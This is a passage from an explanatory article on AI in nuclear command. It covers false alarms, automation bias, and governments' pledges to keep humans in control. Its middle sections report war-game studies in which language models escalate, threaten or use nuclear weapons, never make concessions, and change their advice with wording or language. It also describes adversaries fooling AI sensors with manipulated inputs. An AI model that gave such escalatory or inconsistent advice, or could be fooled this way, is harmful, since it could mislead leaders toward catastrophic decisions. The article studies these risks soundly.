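But there are simpler ways to deal with it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also mentions the letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard each missile submarine. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed that a president who receives a warning decide what should happen if the attack proves real and kills him. American forces would carry out the decision only after they had confirmed several nuclear explosions and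 some hours had passed. Both methods preserve the ability to retaliate without relying on software to determine whether an attack is happening.

The Soviet Union had a better reason to want a dead hand. Its geography made submarines harder to deploy, so it relied more on land-based missiles, and its leaders doubted that their command system would survive an attack. A small nuclear power that fears for its leaders could be in a similar position today. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that forces able to survive an attack would reduce the temptation to automate, but such a state may not be able to afford them.

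An automated system would also have to work in a war that was destroying the sensors and links it depended on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs, and that no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. Requiring an officer to approve each launch would help less than it seems to, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz raised this objection to the proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

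In 2010 automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in share value within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a mistaken nuclear launch. The United States cannot recall its long-range missiles or destroy them in flight once it has fired them in earnest. Adding a way to do so would satisfy the last of Lin's criteria, but an enemy might discover the signal and use it to disable a real retaliation.

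## How could AI in nuclear command make nuclear war more likely?

The main danger of AI in nuclear command is that it could help convince leaders of something false. Software might report an attack that isn't happening, or recommend escalation to an officer who has no time to question it. Even AI that works perfectly could do harm if it leaves leaders less time to decide or leads them to believe that an enemy can find their missiles. Early-warning systems have produced serious false alarms since 1960, but AI is not known to have started a nuclear crisis.

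### False alarms

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack, and the computer that processed its signals rated the warning as almost certain to be real. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its designers had not allowed for echoes from an object so far away. Officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the United Nations.

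On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

The following June, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused two more alarms within a week. The warning network constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles on the screens jumped around in a way it wouldn't in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

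The best-known Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov later admitted that he had not been sure. He had no authority to launch missiles, so if he had reported a real attack, war would have become more likely but not certain.

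In all these cases, people had information that the warning software did not use. They knew where Khrushchev was, what the sensors were showing, and what a real attack should look like. A modern AI system could use some of this information and compare sensors faster than an officer on the telephone. But engineers would have to foresee which facts mattered. The false alarms were caused by the moon, a training exercise, a broken chip and sunlit clouds, which have little in common, and software trained on the first three might not have recognised the fourth.

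The record of past false alarms is weak evidence that people are good at spotting them. It is biased in favour of human judgment, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few historians would be left to count it. The record is also short. Even if people wrongly acted on one serious false alarm in five, there would be about a one-in-three chance that five in a row ended without a launch.

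People also reject correct warnings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Better software could therefore prevent some disasters, and a fair comparison has to count both human and machine mistakes.

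In a nuclear warning centre, believing a false alarm is more dangerous than dismissing a real attack. A state with submarines at sea can still retaliate if an officer dismisses a real attack, but an officer who believes a false alarm may lead the state to start the war it was trying to deter. A habit of doubting warnings is therefore useful, even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Why most alarms would be false

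Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 percent.

If the system gives an alarm, the chance that there is a real attack is only about 1 percent. A president deciding how to respond needs to know this figure, rather than the 99 percent chance that the system would detect an attack. Over 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,099 alarms would be real.

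In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | About 1% |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | About 9% |
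| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | About 91% |
| Crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | About 50% |

Even if AI cut false alarms to a tenth of their original number, about 91 percent of the remaining alarms on an ordinary day would still be false. Raising the detection rate for real attacks from 99 to 100 percent would make almost no difference to that share. Before that cut, the hypothetical system gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, which is less often than real systems have. The American system gave at least four serious false alarms between 1960 and 1980.

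Engineers would struggle to show that a new system was even that good. To be 95 percent confident that it gave false alarms on no more than 1 day in 10,000, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. After any major change to the software, they would have to start the test again. They could test it much faster in simulations, but a simulation contains only the problems that its designers thought of. No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so software that learns from data would have to learn to recognize a real attack, the most important category, entirely from tests and imagined examples.

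An alarm should be taken much more seriously in a crisis. With the original system, about 91 percent of alarms would be real, but one in eleven would still be false. This assumes that the crisis doesn't affect the sensors. In practice, both sides would be moving forces, holding exercises and perhaps jamming each other's radars, and software trained on peacetime data would be operating in conditions that were rare in that data. If false alarms became ten times as common, about half of all alarms would be false. Nobody would know the real chance of an attack that day, and a leader who overestimated it would trust the alarm too much.

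Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more than improving the first. If an alarm required both the satellite and a radar with the same error rates to indicate an attack, about 99 percent of alarms would be real, even on an ordinary day. This benefit depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, it might make the same mistake about each, and officers would take the matching results for independent confirmation.

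### Whether people would catch the mistake

A false alarm leads to war only if someone believes it. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, could make people more likely to do so. In conventional war, it contributed to two accidents in 2003 that involved American Patriot air-defence batteries and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an organisation that relied on automated settings by default.

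To test how people respond to such aids, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with a partly hidden aircraft.

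These figures suggest that a little knowledge of AI is riskier than none. But they measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not the advice was right, so they also count people who used the software well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring harmful trust. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

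So military training may help, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that it was the cause, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The researchers report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

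Neither experiment is much like a missile warning. The participants knew that the advice might be wrong, they judged ten aircraft in a few minutes, and no lives were at stake. A warning officer might watch a reliable system for years before its first serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for missile warning, making the software more accurate could make its rare mistakes harder to catch. The experiments also tested only whether people acted on bad advice, not whether they would overlook a danger because the software hadn't flagged it.

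### How AI models fail

Older warning computers followed rules that engineers wrote, so engineers could usually find the faulty part after a false alarm. An AI model has no such rules to check. If it reported an attack, it might be unable to give officers a reason they could check in the few minutes available. It could produce an explanation in fluent English, but that explanation might not describe what had caused the output.

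AI mistakes can also look more convincing than those of older systems. In 1980 the jumping numbers on the screens helped officers recognise a malfunction. A language model summarising the same data might have produced a coherent paragraph about a growing attack. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A confidence score would not solve this, since in 1960 the computer assigned high confidence to a false warning caused by the moon. A model's confidence is a poor guide in situations unlike those it was trained on, such as a nuclear attack.

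An enemy could also deliberately cause the AI to make mistakes. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on it, though drivers could still read it. A state might use similar tricks to hide its launchers, which could be stabilising if the state felt safer as a result. Making a harmless object look like a missile would be much more dangerous. A third country or a terrorist group might do this if it wanted two nuclear powers to fight. However, attackers would need to know a lot about software that states keep secret, and they could not easily practise. The danger is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes from tests on road signs and photographs, not on warning systems.

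### War games played by language models

Language models might also influence a nuclear decision as advisers, and researchers have tested this by having them play war games. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. In each run, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack.

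All five models tended to escalate at first, and all but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 sometimes used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No company sells such a model as an adviser, so its result mainly shows how much that training matters.

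The results also depend on how people set up the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the randomness of its output reduced its escalation score by up to 48 percent. Telling it to consider de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. The model still escalated somewhat under every setting they tried. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation this much, a commander who writes an aggressive prompt can presumably increase it.

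*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

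At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a side at least threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
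| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 percent of those without one, so a tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

The rules explain part of this violence, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps and never made it milder. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning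 in one case and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

The post objects that news coverage portrayed the machines as bloodthirsty. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but it doesn't refute the results. Accidents cannot explain why the models never made a concession, and in a real crisis the side more willing to escalate may also seem to have an advantage.

The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation, and gave eight models a fixed list of options for each. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

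In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 percent of answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both are Chinese models. Actual use was below 2 percent for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different forces and doctrines.

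The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying than the averages. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once would have no way of knowing that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

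Nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of Payne's games but in less than 2 percent of these answers, partly because the first is a share of games and the second a share of decisions. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, about half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from opponents who kept escalating.

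Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a single-move game where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs but 17 percent of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93 percent, while adding one to write it in Japanese gave 37 percent.

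Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language. They may have been trying to win, since the prompt included nothing about casualties or morality. But the advice should not change with the language of the analysis, and few officers would think to check whether it had.

### What the games can show

The games are weak evidence about how a real nuclear war would start. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that war games exist mainly to study human judgment, so a game without people provides data only about the models. They suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been published about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. This explanation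 is reasonable but untested, since developers don't publish their training data.

The games also leave out most of a real command system, including codes, several layers of officers and a leader who might die in the war. Much of the AI in such a system would process radar or satellite signals, and a language model's tendency to make threats has little bearing on that. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot say whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be.

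The games are much better evidence about models as advisers. They show that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, a country's name or the language of its analysis, and that it may change when someone repeats the question. If a president's staff used such a model to draw up options, nuclear threats could end up on the list more or less by chance. Researchers have not yet tested whether leaders who receive this advice become more likely to act on it. The experiments on automation bias make that plausible, but identifying an aircraft is a very different task from ordering a nuclear strike.

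### Less time to decide

AI could give a president more time by assessing a warning faster, but it could also speed up the war the president is trying to understand. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used an AI system called Maven to send commanders information about targets in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. This helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

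Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state under a similar attack might lose radars and command posts within hours, before its leaders knew whether the enemy was also trying to destroy their nuclear forces. Its leaders could prepare for this by planning to launch at the first warning, or by authorizing military commanders to launch without them. Either plan would make a false alarm more dangerous, because fewer people would have to believe it for a launch to follow. Nobody knows how likely leaders are to adopt such plans, since no nuclear power has faced an attack on this scale.

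It is also hard for one side to give up speed on its own. A government that decides slowly and carefully guards against its own mistakes, but it may lose its forces if its rival acts faster. Both sides could therefore buy faster software even if both would prefer a slower crisis.

### Fear of losing the means to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Most would survive because they are hidden in submarines or on trucks that move around the countryside. AI could help an enemy find them by searching more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts could.

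Mobile missiles are probably the more exposed of the two, though they have been very hard to find in the past. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. The difficulty is largely that a launcher can move after it is seen. If it drives at 50 kilometres an hour and the latest picture of it is 30 minutes old, it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If software and more satellites cut the delay to five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. The area would be smaller still if the launcher had to stay on roads, though tunnels, clouds and decoys would help its crew hide it.

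Submarines are harder to find because sea water blocks light and radio waves, so hunters depend mostly on sound. AI can pick out faint patterns in noise, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. An attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If it had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each of eight submarines, it would have only a 43 percent chance of destroying them all, and a single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The danger is much greater for a state like Britain or France, which normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol.

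There is no public evidence that any state can reliably track another's missile submarines, with or without AI. But a government may still fear that an enemy can track its submarines, because it can see the enemy's satellites and drones but not how good the software behind them is, and cautious planners tend to assume the worst. The enemy could not easily reassure them, because it would have to reveal how well its intelligence worked.

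A state that fears for its forces can respond safely by building more submarines or better decoys. It can also take riskier steps, such as spreading out its launchers early in a crisis, which may look like preparation for an attack, or planning to fire before the enemy's missiles arrive. A leader whose submarines are sure to survive can wait even when an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real, because retaliation will still be possible after the warheads land. But a leader who thinks AI has exposed every launcher may feel forced to act on an alarm that is only 9 percent likely to be real.

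## What have the nuclear-armed states promised about AI?

The United States, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, Russia, Israel and North Korea, have made no comparable pledge about AI. Most of these promises are government policy or diplomats' remarks, and only the United States has put part of its promise into law. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

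### The American, British and French pledge

In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry promised in an AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the country used in its strategic systems. That summer, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" their own decisions about using nuclear weapons. In October the United States said in its Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

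These statements are policy. No legislature voted on them, and any of the three governments could drop its pledge by publishing a new policy.

The joint pledge covers the work that informs a launch decision as well as the decision itself. Judging whether a radar signal is a real attack is part of informing the president, so a government that let software make this judgment alone would presumably be breaking its promise. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". "Involvement" is also a weak standard, because an officer who reads out a summary written by software would count as involved.

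The United States tried to get other countries to adopt the pledge. It put almost the same words into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped them from the revised version that November. The hosts of the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul used them again in the summit's document. Nearly all of the states that endorsed that document have no nuclear weapons, so the rule did not apply to them.

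The pledge has outlasted the American administration that made it. On October 31, 2025, nine months after President Trump returned to office, the French delegate addressed a UN committee on behalf of France, Britain and the United States. The statement, *Explanation of vote* (2025), describes human control as the three countries' "long-standing commitment". In June 2026, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had banned AI-controlled launches. This removed an internal rule for American officials but left in place the joint pledge and the law that Congress had passed in the meantime.

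### The American law

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

This law is stronger than a posture review because a president cannot cancel it with a memorandum. It would also be hard to reconcile with the automated response system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

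But the provision is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and sets no penalty. It deals with how American forces carry out a decision, and much less with how the president reaches one. Software that assessed a warning and recommended a strike would be compatible with it as long as people then carried out the order. In 2023, members of both parties had proposed a stricter law that would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but Congress ended its term without passing it.

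### China and the United States

In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge. China partly did so on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The affirmation is a political statement that each government put in its own summary of the meeting. They signed no joint text, and Biden had only two months left in office. The affirmation is still the most important of these promises, because it is the only one that two nuclear rivals have made to each other.

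This promise is also narrower than the Western pledge, since it covers the decision but not the actions that inform it or carry it out. A state could keep it while software assessed the warning, ranked the options and predicted the enemy's response, as long as a leader made the final choice. This may have made it easier for China to accept. Less than a year later, explaining China's vote on the UN resolution, its delegate said that China favoured "people-centered" military AI and had always kept its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. He did not repeat the phrase "human control". A weapon can be controllable without a person making every decision about it, though the different wording may only reflect diplomatic style.

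### The other five

India and Pakistan both endorsed the principle while explaining why they had abstained on the resolution. Pakistan's delegate said that only humans should take decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). India's delegate said three days later that humans would take such decisions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Having both positions on record is useful because the two countries had fought for four days that May. But these were only remarks, and neither delegate described a rule or procedure for putting the principle into practice.

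India's remark fits its published nuclear doctrine, under which only civilian political leaders can authorise retaliation. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from an Indian think tank, finds little indication that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term. It gives two reasons: politicians keep firm control of the weapons, and India's military AI industry is still young. Only the first is likely to last. The article also argues against "doctrinal rigidity" while India's rivals adopt AI, and says India should upgrade its nuclear command system.

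Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but Russia has not promised to keep AI out of that decision. Its delegate told the UN's First Committee that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and that any commitment made without such definitions would be speculative and open to many interpretations (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

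North Korea has come closest to promising automatic launch. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This probably means that officers would follow a plan the leadership had approved in advance, since there is no public evidence that a machine would launch the weapons. But the law would make it hard for North Korea to promise that its leader will make each launch decision at the time.

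Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. If it promised that a person would decide whether to use them, it would be admitting that it had them.

### What the General Assembly demanded

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. Klare describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks. A committee approved it in the autumn by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On December 1 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations.

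In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly made four main points:

- It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
- It urged "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies affirming this, and to state that AI-enabled systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also inform other states, voluntarily and without harming their security, how they put these policies into practice.
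- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

The Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, so "demands" has no more legal force than "asks". The request for published policies may not apply to all nine nuclear-armed states, because UN documents normally use "nuclear-weapon States" for the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

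The demand is broader than any of the earlier promises because it covers every part of NC3, including communication links and routine data processing. But Mexico did not ask states to keep AI out of NC3, or to have a person approve every step. Software could still search satellite data for missile launches, or block an intruder on a network, as long as people supervised it and could intervene. McGuire's complaint about describing the aim as "no AI in NC3" therefore does not apply to this resolution.

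The resolution's wording is vague in important places. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not take into account what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. The phrase "initiate decisions" is particularly unclear. An automatic warning that sends officers to wake the president initiates a decision, though Mexico presumably meant software that starts a launch.

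In the preamble, the Assembly also listed its concerns that AI could distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to respond, and produce false or misleading outputs. It took note of the affirmation by China and the United States. It also noted the broader Western pledge, but attributed it only to France and Britain, although the United States had made it too.

### What happened in 2026

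The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, also failed. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty and any of them can block a final document, so an agreed passage on AI would have had Russia's consent, which none of the existing promises has. It would still have been only a political commitment, and it would not have applied to India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

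In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This resembles a hotline more than a limit on weapons. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. This would help only if someone answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

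After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Taken literally, this goes much further than the 2024 affirmation, because it covers every military decision, not only nuclear ones. It would even rule out fully autonomous weapons, which American policy permits, so it is more likely a loose summary of a conversation than a new policy. It is also one side's account, from an official who is not responsible for nuclear weapons, and "involved" is a weaker word than "control".

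The latest appeal came from states that have renounced nuclear weapons. At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, 75 countries called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the dangers of adding AI to nuclear command, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (December 2026). The appeal shows that the concern is widespread, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

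### How the promises compare

| Promise | What it covers | Status, and who must follow it | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of British nuclear weapons | Policy of the British government | No outside check |
| American, British and French pledge, 2022, repeated in 2025 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Policy of the three governments | No outside check |
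| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Much the same, for decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy of the US government | No outside check |
| US and Chinese affirmation, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement by the two presidents | No outside check |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy; the US government | Congress can question officials and withhold money |
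| Indian and Pakistani statements, autumn 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Diplomats' remarks; nobody | No outside check |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole of NC3 | UN recommendation; nobody | States may report voluntarily |
| Treasury Secretary's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | All military decisions | An official's remark; nobody | No outside check |
| Appeal by ban treaty states, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in nuclear command | Political appeal; nobody | No outside check |

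The AI incident channel is not in the table because it does not restrict the use of AI.

All the promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only the Western pledge and resolution 80/23 clearly cover AI that assesses warnings or proposes options. The narrower promises do little to stop a state from using AI in these ways, although these are the uses in which a machine's mistake could most easily mislead a leader. The governments that made the Western pledge interpret it for themselves, and they voted against the resolution.

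### Why states that accept the principle did not vote for the resolution

The nuclear-armed states gave quite different reasons for their votes.

| State | Vote | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The resolution paid too little attention to the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | It was premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first, together with other questions of strategic stability |
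| Israel, North Korea | Against | None, though both explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions |
| China | Abstained | It overstated the risks, touched on sensitive systems and neglected the concerns of nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | States do not yet agree on the concepts, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | It ignored risks outside NC3, and the different practices of states in publishing sensitive information |

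The United States, Britain and France had some basis for complaining that the resolution said too little about the benefits of AI. It did mention opportunities, but mainly ways AI could help with disarmament, and not that better software might prevent a false alarm. But this complaint does not explain why they voted against the resolution. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits, and both voted in favour. Japan and India had similar concerns and abstained. The three governments could have abstained too, and repeated their pledge in the same statement.

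The United States probably voted against the nuclear resolution partly because it opposes UN rules on AI of any kind. It also voted against the Assembly's general resolution on military AI that year. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), a publication by disarmament campaigners, quotes the American delegation as saying that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Britain and France neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so they must have voted against the nuclear one because of something about nuclear weapons.

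RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* suggests that the nuclear-armed states were guarding against the new expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. ORF also thinks they wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. This is the most convincing explanation for Britain and France. Both reject the ban treaty, and both had watched the states without nuclear weapons use the General Assembly to start negotiations on it. They are free to interpret a pledge they wrote themselves, but a resolution gives more than 100 other governments a reason to ask every year whether they are complying.

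Mexico's experience supports this view. It told the committee that its resolution would cost nothing and create no new process. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of its original ambition to win wider support, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the resolution. If wording had been the main obstacle, these concessions should have won over at least one of them, though some may have abstained rather than voted against because of the changes.

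Secrecy mattered more to China and Pakistan. But the Assembly asked states only to volunteer information that would not harm national security, so a state could have complied by publishing a single sentence. China also abstained in a separate vote on the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda, which suggests that it was reluctant to discuss nuclear command at the UN at all. Pakistan voted for that paragraph.

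Pakistan's other objection, the strongest criticism of the resolution's content, was that decision support tools and autonomous weapons outside NC3 could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This is right, and software that finds missile launchers is an example. But it is a reason for a second resolution on those systems, and only a weak reason to oppose this one.

The nuclear-armed states may also want to keep their options open. Alice Saltini, a researcher at the European Leadership Network, has compared what American, Chinese and Russian sources have written about AI in nuclear command, and ORF reproduces her comparison. Sources from all three countries describe AI as useful for early warning and for supporting commanders' decisions, and some of the Russian ones mention planning for retaliation. These uses would not necessarily violate the resolution, as long as people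 remained in control. But a government that has not yet decided how much to rely on such software has a reason to avoid promising oversight of the whole system.

Russia's demand for definitions has some merit. Russia could argue that Perimeter, its "dead hand" launch system, is under human control because officers in a bunker would make the final decision, and other governments might disagree. But agreeing on definitions could take many years, and the promise that China and the United States made in Lima is already clear enough to rule out a machine that decides on its own to launch.

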